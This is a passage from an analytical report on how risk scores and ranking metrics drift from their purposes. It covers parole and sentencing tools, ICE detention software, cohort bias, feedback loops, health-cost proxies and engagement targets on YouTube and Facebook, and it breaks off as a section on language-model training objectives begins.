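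The prison population rose from 28,093 to 29,142 during 2024. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, cite a forecast that Landry's changes to parole will double it by 2034. The forecast covers the whole rollback, including the end of parole for new crimes, so it is little help in judging TIGER's effect.

Some legal scholars think the law breaks the constitutional ban on increasing a sentence retroactively. Their best precedent in Louisiana is *Paul Massey v. Louisiana Department of Public Safety & Corrections*, in which the state's supreme court restored a prisoner's eligibility for good time because a later law had created a significant risk of keeping him in prison longer. But a challenge might fail, because parole was never guaranteed, whereas good time is automatic once earned, and the US Supreme Court has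 upheld some retroactive changes to parole, such as longer gaps between hearings. The low-risk condition was still in the statute in July 2026.

### COMPAS at sentencing

Wisconsin's corrections department used COMPAS to plan treatment and supervision. Its agents also wrote the presentence reports that judges read, and they included the scores. Judges therefore saw COMPAS scores when they passed sentence, although no legislature had decided that they should.

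In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk for pretrial, general and violent recidivism. His presentence report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The judge still cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, as a reason to rule out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

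Loomis appealed, partly because the formula was a trade secret and he couldn't check how it had produced his score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider COMPAS but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

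The court required presentence reports to carry five warnings:

- The company treats the formula as a trade secret.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores rate minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
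- Its developers made it for the corrections department's decisions, not for sentencing.

The court's distinction is hard to apply. The court allowed judges to use the score to divert low-risk people from prison, but a judge who does this is using the score to help decide who goes to prison. The limits didn't help Loomis, because the trial judge said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

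Tim Brennan, who co-founded the company behind COMPAS, had already testified about this use in another Wisconsin case. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecutor had agreed to recommend a year in the county jail. After seeing Zilly's scores, the judge rejected the deal and sent him to state prison for two years. According to ProPublica's 2016 investigation, Brennan told the court that he hadn't designed the software for sentencing and had "wanted to stay away from the courts". His view had softened as he realised how many decisions courts make, but he still disliked the idea of COMPAS being the only evidence for one. The judge then cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given in the first place without COMPAS.

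### The immigration tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced its Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in 2013. The software rated the danger to the public and risk of flight posed by each person the agency arrested, then recommended detention or release. Officers could override the recommendation, and the law required them to detain some people whatever their rating. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2015 that the tool was time-consuming and wasn't effective at determining whom to release.

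ICE stopped the software from recommending bond, and in 2017, after President Trump ordered wider use of detention, it stopped the software from recommending release. The software could still rate someone low risk, but it could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor.

Civil liberties lawyers obtained records from ICE's New York office and sued. The records showed that the office released about 47% of the people rated low risk from 2013 to June 2017, but only about 3% from then until September 2019. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a federal judge found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the office had a policy of denying release to almost everyone. He ordered the office to decide each case individually while the lawsuit continued.

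The missing option probably wasn't the main cause of the fall in releases, because officers had always been free to overrule the software and the administration was telling them to detain more people. The edit brought the software's recommendations into line with the new policy. Before 2017, an officer who detained a low-risk person might have had to explain why he was ignoring a recommendation to release, but the edited software no longer made that recommendation.

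In July 2025 ICE told its officers to treat people who had entered the country without inspection as ineligible for bond, no matter how long ago they had arrived. Many federal judges rejected this reading of the law. Where the agency follows it, a risk rating has little effect, because officers will detain the person anyway.

### How a new use changes the cost of an error

The same errors in a score can do far more damage in one use than in another. The table shows an invented score applied to 1,000 prisoners. The figures roughly match those published for TIGER, with 46% of people rated above low risk, 42% returning to prison and 80% of forecasts correct.

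| Rating and outcome | People | Higher ratings bring counselling | Higher ratings rule out parole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above low risk, would return | 340 | Get help that may work | Stay in prison longer |
| Above low risk, would not return | 120 | Take a course they don't need | Stay in prison longer for no benefit |
| Low risk, would return | 80 | Miss help they needed | Get a hearing, and the board may refuse |
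| Low risk, would not return | 460 | Lose nothing | Get a hearing |

Suppose the counselling course takes 100 hours and losing parole means an average of three more years in prison. Sending the 120 wrongly flagged people to counselling would waste a total of 12,000 hours, or less than a year and a half, while denying them parole would add 360 years in prison.

The best cut-off changes as well. As with Philadelphia's murder forecasts, it depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. For counselling, a missed case might be four times as bad as a false alarm, so the prison should offer the course to anyone with more than a 20% chance of returning. For parole, many people would say that three needless years in prison are at least twice as bad as releasing someone who later returns, so the state should bar only people with more than a 67% chance from a hearing. Someone with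 a 50% chance should get both the course and the hearing.

Missed cases also matter less under the Louisiana law, because the board can still refuse parole to a prisoner wrongly rated low risk. But it can't correct the mistake when a prisoner is wrongly rated moderate risk, because he never gets a hearing. This is a reason to set a high cut-off for denying hearings, yet Louisiana denied them to everyone above the lowest category.

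The 340 people correctly forecast to return include some who would go back for a technical violation, such as missing a curfew. Keeping a man in prison for three years to prevent that is much harder to justify than offering him counselling, and the score doesn't distinguish him from someone who would commit a robbery.

### Whether a legislature can settle the matter

The obvious reply is that legislatures may lawfully choose new purposes for a tool, and that elected lawmakers have a better claim to do so than its designers. Louisiana's parole board makes this argument, calling the 2024 reforms a "deliberate policy choice" that reflects the will of the state's citizens. The bill's text was public, and lawmakers debated and passed it openly. The argument is much weaker in the other two cases, because officials brought COMPAS into Wisconsin's sentencing reports and ICE edited its own software.

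Louisiana's lawmakers were entitled to make parole rarer, but a vote can't make a score suitable for a new use. The law requires a "validated" instrument. Validation can show that people with moderate ratings return to prison more often than people with low ones, but it can't show that the difference is large enough to justify years in prison. Lawmakers had to make that judgement themselves, and they made it without defining "low risk", because they left the choice of tool and cut-off to the department.

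Courts and agencies have tried several limits on how officials use scores. Indiana's supreme court ruled in *Malenchik v. State* (2010) that judges may consider scores but may not treat them as aggravating or mitigating factors or use them to set the length of a sentence. Like the rules in *Loomis*, this relies on judges to know what influenced them and to report it honestly. A written warning is an even weaker limit. The judge in *Loomis* had one in front of him, but it contained no guidance on how much less to trust the score.

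A more practical limit is to let a score help people but not hurt them. Since 2002, Virginia's sentencing guidelines have used a score to recommend alternatives to prison for some nonviolent offenders, and a high score leaves the ordinary recommendation in place. Similarly, under Louisiana's old parole rule, a low rating reduced the number of votes a prisoner needed, and a prisoner with a higher rating still got a hearing. This limit is easy to check, since anyone can see whether a person with a bad score is worse off than a person with no score. But it is also easy to repeal, as Louisiana did by amending one subsection of its parole law. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *Parole Decisions* (2024), issued seven weeks after the change took effect, still listed the score as one of eight things to consider.

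## Scores that outlast their data and scores that change it

Louisiana's lawmakers had to vote before a TIGER score could keep anyone from a parole hearing, but two other kinds of drift can happen without a decision. The world can change while an agency keeps using the same formula, and an agency's response to a score can change the records that later seem to confirm it.

### Predictions from an older bail system

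In the invented Alder County, the score became outdated when text reminders reduced missed hearings. Real bail scores may have the same problem. In *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson point out that legislators in all fifty states changed their pretrial systems within about five years, often adopting risk scores as part of the reform. The scores came from records of the old system, and Koepke and Robinson call their forecasts "zombie predictions". If reforms help people return to court, the scores overstate the risk of missed hearings, and judges who trust them may detain people who would now come back.

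This is an inference from the age of the data and the effect of reminders on attendance, not a measurement of any tool's error after a reform. Some errors could go in the opposite direction. Under money bail, judges tended to release people who seemed reliable in ways their files didn't record. If a reform also releases people who seem less reliable, people with the same file may do worse than the score predicts.

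New York's current score is based on arrests from before the state's bail reform, but it still ranked defendants well in 2022 and 2023. This is only a partial test, because a score can rank people well even if all its forecasts are too high.

### Cohort bias in Chicago

Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, measured such an error directly, though among ordinary children rather than defendants. They used a study that began in the mid-1990s with children from a representative set of Chicago neighbourhoods. The 1,057 participants formed an older group, born between 1979 and 1988, and a younger group, born in the mid-1990s. The researchers fitted models to the older group to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to the younger group.

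One model used six classic risk factors, such as sex, self-control and family poverty. Another selected from 35 factors, including neighbourhood conditions.

| Model fitted to the older group | AUC, older group | AUC, younger group | Overprediction for the younger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six factors | 0.726 | 0.669 | 89% |
| 35 factors | 0.730 | 0.712 | 56% |

Both models had matched the older group's arrest rates almost perfectly. In the younger group, someone with a 30% forecast from the six-factor model had only about a 16% chance of arrest. Montana and colleagues call this cohort bias. They found it among Black, Latino and white participants alike, and leaving out drug arrests made almost no difference. Adding arrests at 17 or 18 as a predictor reduced the overprediction to about 67% and 35%, so including a criminal record corrects only part of the error.

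The rankings changed too. That matters to an agency that supervises only the riskiest quarter of its cases, which might not mind if every forecast were too high by the same proportion. The researchers ranked the younger group with models fitted to the older group, and again with models fitted to the younger group itself. On average, only 53% of the people in the top quarter were the same in both rankings.

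Arrests had fallen steeply in Chicago between the two groups' early adulthoods. According to an earlier analysis that Montana and colleagues cite, changes in behaviour and changes in policing contributed about equally to the difference between cohorts. The old models therefore overstated both how much crime young people would commit and how readily the police would arrest them. Robert Sampson, one of the researchers, lists more changes in his later book *Marked by Time* (2026), including lead exposure, community organisations and technology. He argues that these changes undermine the idea of timeless rules for predicting risk.

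### Why newer data only partly help

The obvious remedy is to refit the score on recent cases, but agencies often don't. Montana and colleagues report that agencies commonly go ten or even fifteen years between updates, and New York's pretrial agency used a formula from 2003 for more than fifteen years.

The weights in the Chicago models had changed as well, so a quick correction, such as lowering everyone's forecast by the same proportion, wouldn't have fixed them. In the older group, people whose caregivers were first-generation immigrants were less likely to be arrested than otherwise similar people, but in the younger group they were more likely. Having a single caregiver mattered little in the older group but was one of the strongest predictors in the younger one.

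Even a full refit always uses old data, because designers must wait for outcomes. When PATTERN came out, for example, it was based on releases at least four years old. Designers who refit a score also assume that the near future will resemble the recent past. Many of the declines in arrests have since stopped or reversed, so a score fitted to the years of decline could now predict too few arrests.

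Montana and colleagues suggest giving recent cases more weight, or adding measures of the social forces that affect a whole generation. Favouring recent cases leaves designers with less usable data, which is a serious problem if the outcome is rare. Measuring those social forces is hard, and adding census data on neighbourhoods at several ages didn't reduce the bias in the team's own models. They still need to test whether people already in the justice system show the same pattern. They also note that judges who rely on experience may be just as out of date.

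### Supervision that confirms a rating

Feedback is harder to correct because the misleading records are new. Suppose a probation department rates 1,000 people high risk and 1,000 low risk, but the rating is worthless. In each group, 300 people will face a new charge within a year, and another 350 will only break a condition of probation, such as a ban on drug use. Officers see the high-risk group every week and catch 60% of these rule-breakers, but they see the low-risk group twice a year and catch 10%.

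| Invented figures | Rated high risk | Rated low risk |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Face a new charge | 300 | 300 |
| Only break a condition | 350 | 350 |
| Caught breaking a condition | 210 | 35 |
| Recorded failures | 510 (51%) | 335 (33.5%) |

If the target outcome includes technical violations, a validation study will find that people rated high risk fail about one and a half times as often as the others. The rating seems to work, even though the two groups behave identically. If designers refit the score on these records, the traits that put people in the high-risk group will gain weight. The violations also go into people's files, and many scores count earlier failures under supervision as a predictor. A man who had to report every week because of his score may therefore start his next sentence with a higher score.

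In Philadelphia's randomised trial, intensive supervision led to more hearings for technical violations. CrimeSolutions reports that 29% of the closely supervised men had such a hearing within a year, compared with 12.4% of the others. *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime* (Hyatt and Barnes, 2015) reports that new charges hardly differed, at 40.5% and 41.6%. Better detection can't explain the whole gap in violations, because the closely supervised men also had more appointments to miss and faced a zero-tolerance policy.

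Philadelphia's own score was fairly safe from this loop because it predicted charges for serious crimes. But leaving technical violations out of the target doesn't always break the loop, because a drug test or a home visit can lead to a new charge. The chief probation officer of Ventura County, California, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that intensive supervision "can turn up more delinquent behavior than routine supervision".

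Supervision can also reduce crime while it increases violations. *The Effects of Intensive Postrelease Correctional Supervision on Recidivism*, a study of 1,818 people released in 2018, found that intensive supervision reduced reoffending, including violent reoffending, but made people more likely to return to prison for a technical violation. An agency that combined the two outcomes in one measure could miss the drop in reoffending.

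### Patrols sent where past arrests were made

Police patrols can produce the same loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a precinct with one officer and two areas. Each day a program picks an area at random, with odds that depend on each area's recorded crime count. If the officer finds a crime, the program adds it to that area's count. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to the first area and 11% to the second. A fair division would send the officer to the first area 48% of the time, but in the long run the program sends the officer only to the second.

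Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come in no matter where the officer is. By the paper's formula, the first area gets 46% of visits if residents' reports count as much as crimes the officer finds, and 38% if the officer's discoveries count nine times as much. The loop should therefore be weak for burglary, which victims often report, and strong for drug possession, which hardly anyone reports. Ensign and colleagues also showed that a program can learn the true crime rates if it corrects its data for where it sent the officer, but a person's risk score usually has no such correction.

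### A formula for predictions that change their outcomes

These loops are examples of performative prediction, in which acting on a forecast changes the event it was meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, whose 2020 paper founded the study of such forecasts in machine learning, define a model's performative risk as:

PR(θ) = E<sub>Z ~ D(θ)</sub> [ℓ(Z; θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights in the formula, Z for one person's facts and outcome, and ℓ for the size of the error. D(θ) is the set of cases that arises when officials act on the formula, and E means the average over those cases. Changing θ therefore changes the cases as well as the forecasts, whereas in ordinary prediction the cases come from a fixed population.

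An adapted version of the paper's coin-tossing example shows what happens when designers keep refitting. Suppose that without a score, 60% of one group and 40% of another would fail. Once officials act on forecasts, each percentage point that a forecast is above or below 50% raises or lowers the real rate by a third of a point. Designers start with forecasts of 60% and 40%, and the real rates become 63.3% and 36.7%. They refit the score, and the rates move to 64.4% and 35.6%. After several more rounds they settle at 65% and 35%.

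The forecasts are now exactly right and further refitting changes nothing, yet the score itself has created a third of the 30-point gap. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this situation to an echo chamber, since the data that a stable model produces give no reason to change it. A different model might do better, but its designers would have to use it to find out. (If forecasts affect outcomes strongly enough, refitting may never settle at all.)

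A forecast can be right on average for every group and still be useless. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a model can pass every test of whether its predictions match outcomes while explaining none of the variation between people. This would happen if a court gave everyone a 50% forecast, treated everyone the same way and half of every group then failed. The proof does not show how common this is.

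### Errors that prevention hides

Acting on a forecast can also stop the predicted event. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and then looks mistaken because the measures worked. In criminal justice, prevention can make a forecast look either less or more accurate than it was.

| Invented case | Forecast of failure | Risk if left alone | What officials do | Recorded failures | How the score looks |
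|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | Detain everyone | None possible | Untested |
| B | 40% | 40% | Give help that halves the risk | 20% | Too high |
| C | 20% | 40% | Give help that halves the risk | 20% | Correct |

In case A, the court holds five times as many people as would fail if it released them, and it will have no record showing that the forecast was three times too high. Ensign and colleagues point out that parole has the same problem, since agencies learn about recidivism only from people they release. In case B, an agency might lower the scores and withdraw the help, which would raise the failure rate back to 40%. Case C is the most misleading because the score passes its test. If the agency then ended the programme because people at 20% risk didn't seem to need it, failures would double.

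### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two laws describe what happens when people act on measurements. The economist Charles Goodhart stated his at a conference in Sydney in 1975, after relationships that central banks used to set monetary targets had broken down. He said that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he recalls this as a humorous "throwaway line". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note that later writers have interpreted the law more broadly, and themselves use it for several distinct ways in which relying too heavily on a metric can backfire.

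In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper about social programmes, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. He also argued that the number becomes more likely "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Neither law describes the Chicago result. No one was trying to control the link between family background and arrest, which changed because the city did. *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the regularities depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data, and on that reading Goodhart's law fits the old bail scores a little better. Even so, bail reform weakened the old pattern, not pressure on the pattern itself.

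Feedback from supervision looks almost like the opposite of Goodhart's law. With use, a high score becomes a better predictor of recorded failure, while recorded failures become a less reliable measure of what people do. This second effect is closer to Campbell's worry. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* likewise warns against treating performative prediction as another name for Goodhart's law.

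The person being scored has little chance to cheat, although both laws often bring cheating to mind. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* points out that most items in the three most common pretrial tools can't change over time. A defendant can't undo a conviction, though he might lie about his address in an interview.

An agency judged by its recidivism rate has more room to change the data behind it. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 people released from a state's prisons return within three years, 150 of them for technical violations. The director tells officers to punish those violations with two nights in a county jail instead of prison. The recidivism rate drops from 40% to 25%, though nobody on parole behaves any better. The drop would look the same whether the director wanted better figures or thought prison too harsh for a missed appointment. Campbell's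 law is a reason to check such a drop against arrests and convictions, but it isn't evidence that the agency manipulated anything.

### What regular revalidation can detect

Revalidation is good at detecting changed surroundings if the agency compares predicted rates with actual ones. In Chicago, the 35-factor model's AUC fell only from 0.730 to 0.712 in the younger group, so an agency that checked only the AUC would probably have kept a model whose forecasts were 56% too high.

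Testing on new cases is much worse at detecting feedback, because those cases have already been through the same supervision. Testing more people would only give more precise estimates of the 51% and 33.5% in the probation example. Refitting more often, the main remedy for outdated data, can make feedback worse by putting the effects of supervision back into the score sooner. Testing on new cases also can't find errors that the score and the test data share, such as uneven arrest rates.

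Agencies can detect part of the problem by reporting new charges separately from technical violations and by recording how closely officers watched each person. To measure the effect of supervision, they need to compare similar people whom officers supervise differently. Philadelphia's trial provided that comparison. Comparing only the city's high-risk people with its low-risk ones could not have separated their behaviour from the effects of watching them.

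## Proxy targets in health care and online recommendation

Nobody keeps a full record of harm, so researchers can rarely tell how much of it an arrest prediction score misses. American hospitals use similar scores to find patients who need extra care, but they also record patients' illnesses, which makes it much easier to measure what the scores miss.

### A score that predicted spending to find need

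Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial scores to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a large academic hospital's use of one of the most common scores. The score uses a patient's insurance claims from one year to estimate what their care will cost in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

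The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their diagnoses and test results. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Yet the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, subsequent care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

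The formula didn't use race. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, although everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some found it harder to get to a doctor or trusted doctors less, and that some doctors treated them differently. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were. This is label bias, as in Northgate and Southgate, but here the people whom the records cover less fully missed out on care, whereas in Southgate they escaped supervision.

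The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The manufacturer had chosen to predict cost, as most of the industry did. The Society of Actuaries compared ten leading scores by how well they predicted cost. The case for using cost is that insurance claims record it thoroughly, sicker people generally cost more, and the programmes exist partly to save money. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because the programmes mainly prevent emergencies and increase spending on primary care, so a patient with high costs isn't necessarily one they can help.

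To see how much the choice mattered, the researchers built three new scores from the same kind of data and changed only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each score ranked highest.

| Target outcome | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
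| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each score did reasonably well at finding the outcomes it wasn't built to predict, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubled between the first row and the last. Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% who would have been if the hospital had enrolled people at random from each level of the score.

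The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include the change in a later version of the product.

The health score's makers built it to predict cost, so there was a gap from the start between what it predicted and patients' health needs. The gap was fairly easy to reduce because the hospital already had a better measure, patients' diagnoses. Diagnoses are still a proxy, since a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues have since used the same case to study how the choice of predictors affects which patients a score identifies.

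*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test. That is true if the test compares the score with future spending. But comparing the score with diagnoses is also fairly conventional, and that comparison revealed the problem as soon as someone separated the results by race.

### From predicting an outcome to raising it

A recommendation system estimates how likely a user is to click on, comment on or keep watching each available item, then shows the items with the highest estimates. This increases the outcome it predicts, whereas a hospital that predicts high costs isn't trying to cause them. A mismatch between target and purpose can therefore do much more damage in a recommendation system.

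Suppose 100 posts compete for ten places in a feed. Ninety are ordinary and get 5 comments per 1,000 views, and 80% of viewers are glad to have seen them. The other ten are provocative and get 20 comments per 1,000 views, but only 40% of viewers are glad to have seen them.

| Invented feed | Comments per 1,000 views | Viewers glad to have seen a post |
|---|---|---|
| Ten posts at random | 6.5 | 76% |
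| Ten posts with the most predicted comments | 20 | 40% |
| Ten posts at random, once half of all posts are provocative | 12.5 | 60% |

The forecasts in the second row are perfect, so a validation study would find nothing wrong with them, but the feed gets worse because the system acts on them. In the third row, publishers have noticed what spreads and produced more of it, so even users who turn the ranking off see a worse feed. This case fits Goodhart's law much better than an outdated bail score does.

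### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time and surveys

YouTube's recommendations originally favoured videos that people clicked on. In March 2012 the company changed its suggested videos to favour watch time, and it later did the same for search results. In a post explaining the decision, YouTube said the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks even if viewers quickly stopped watching. The company also had commercial reasons. It wanted to compete with television, which the average household watched for several hours a day, and longer viewing earned its partners more revenue.

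Views immediately fell by 20%, while total watch time rose. Some creators made their videos shorter so that more people would finish them, and others made them longer to gain more watch time. YouTube told both groups that these changes might not work, because it was measuring how much a video added to the whole viewing session.

The 2012 post assumed that people who watch more are happier with what they find. In a later YouTube post about the recommendation system, Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at the company, explained the weakness of that assumption by saying that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

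The company had nevertheless set a goal of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. A lawyer questioned Goodrow about the goal in a 2026 trial over claims that YouTube and Instagram were designed to addict children. According to Dawn, Goodrow replied that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time" but to give people the most value. The lawyer showed him company documents that made viewer engagement a priority.

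A spokeswoman quoted by Fortune (2019) said that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". YouTube now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts time spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five. Most people never answer, so engineers trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings, much as chatbot developers do with user ratings. Clicks and ordinary watch time still influence recommendations, so YouTube added the new measure without removing the old ones, which Mahoney and Thelen call layering.

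YouTube also overrules the ratings. Goodrow gave the example of viewers who are very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat. Since 2019 the company has used a model trained on human evaluators' judgements to demote videos that come close to breaking its rules. It reports a 70% fall in the time Americans spent watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewers didn't subscribe to. This shows that demotion reduced viewing, but not that viewers ended up better informed.

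### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". Fortune (2018) reported that he expected people to spend less time on the site. Mosseri explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the News Feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, and posts from friends and family over those from publishers. Zuckerberg cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than talking to each other.

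Internal documents later made public by Frances Haugen, a former employee, show another motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and that staff feared users might eventually leave.

Staff built the first version of the new measure, known as MSI, in just over a month. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and combined the answers with experiments on how feedback affected posting. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a "significant" comment 30. Interactions between strangers counted for less.

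A comment with about five different words could count as significant. Before any adjustment for who was talking to whom, four such comments were worth more than 100 likes, even if all four were insults. The weights also differed from the survey on reshares, since many people had said they put little value on others resharing their posts.

The change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also saw more posts from close connections, which they found more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz report that people spent less time on the platform, but according to a 2019 note described by Metz, MSI increased the time people spent looking at their News Feeds.

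In surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had declined. The head of BuzzFeed complained that its most divisive posts were spreading while its news videos and its articles about animals and self-care struggled. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had pushed its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Publishers and parties had reasons to blame Facebook for their own choices, but the company's data scientists also concluded that weighting reshares heavily made angry voices more prominent.

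In 2020 Facebook staff proposed that it stop boosting posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Early tests on political and health posts had reduced the spread of false content. According to an employee's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea more widely but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This resembles Merton's goal displacement, because MSI (meaningful social interactions), a measure introduced to improve people's well-being, had become a reason to reject a change that might improve it. But Zuckerberg may have wanted engagement all along.

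Later that year the company cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. Staff had also considered setting it at half a point, and asked the communications team which figure would be more "externally defendable".

### What users say they want

Neither company's documents show how far engagement differs from what users would choose. Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users to rate the top ten tweets in their ranked feeds and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall but gave lower ratings to the political ones, which were angrier and more hostile to the other side. Engagement is therefore of some use as a guide to what people want, but it is a poor guide for politics.

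The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so the feed may have left out polite opponents whom users would have welcomed.

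Later studies also find a gap between engagement and what users say they want. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that feeds ranked by the values users chose had no correlation with the engagement ranking. This doesn't show that users would prefer the feeds based on their values. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted, while 29% preferred the baseline feed. Preferences were almost evenly split among people who filled in structured settings instead, so how a company asks users what they want seems to matter.

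Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 young Americans who said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with poor sources. When asked to design a feed for an invented person, they chose better sources. The researchers had selected people with this gap, so the study can't show how common it is. Choosing for someone else may also bring out good intentions that people don't act on when choosing for themselves.

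The largest recent experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested targets that neither users nor platforms had chosen. The researchers used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as one that favoured political posts likely to appeal to both parties.

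On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences. A target can therefore be better for society, at least by this measure, even if users like the platform slightly less, and it need not greatly reduce the time they spend there.

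### Why companies change targets more often than courts

Designers in criminal justice sometimes replace a target, as they did with bail scores and Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, but they do it far less often than these companies. One reason is that a platform can test a new ranking on millions of people and see the effect on use within weeks, while a court must wait years to learn whom the police arrest. Platforms can also ask users what they thought of a video, but a probation department has no similar way to ask the victims of unreported crimes.

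Companies also have a stronger incentive than probation departments to change a bad target. Facebook's managers acted in 2017 because falling engagement threatened the business. A probation department doesn't lose customers when its score predicts the wrong thing, because the people it misjudges can't leave.

But frequent changes of target don't necessarily bring a system closer to what its users want. YouTube accepted fewer views to get longer viewing, and Facebook's leaders were willing to lose viewing time to get more interaction. These changes are drift by the report's definition, even though the companies made them openly and on purpose. Throughout, the companies still had an interest in people coming back.

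In the 2026 trial, the plaintiff's lawyer presented Instagram "milestones" that projected daily use per user would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. Zuckerberg disputed the lawyer's interpretation of them. An internal email from 2016, reported in The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*, gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent".

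Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since added a survey to its short-video service. Meta's engineers report in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) that when their older rules identified a video as matching someone's interests, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%.

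The model's score is now one input to the ranking, and the engineers judged each use of it a success partly because more users came back. Since ratings and use rose together, the test can't show which one Meta would favour if they conflicted. Zuckerberg's response to the 2020 proposal on reshares is better evidence, because the company expected a conflict in that case.

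## How language models get their objectives and how these have changed

A language model is a program that learns to continue text, and a chatbot is a language model that developers have trained further to give answers people want. Meta trained a model on survey responses to predict which videos people would like, and chatbot developers similarly train models to predict which answers people would like. Because nobody has a formula for a good answer, developers use proxies at almost every step of turning a purpose, such as being helpful and honest, into a number that training can raise.

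### From a purpose to a training signal

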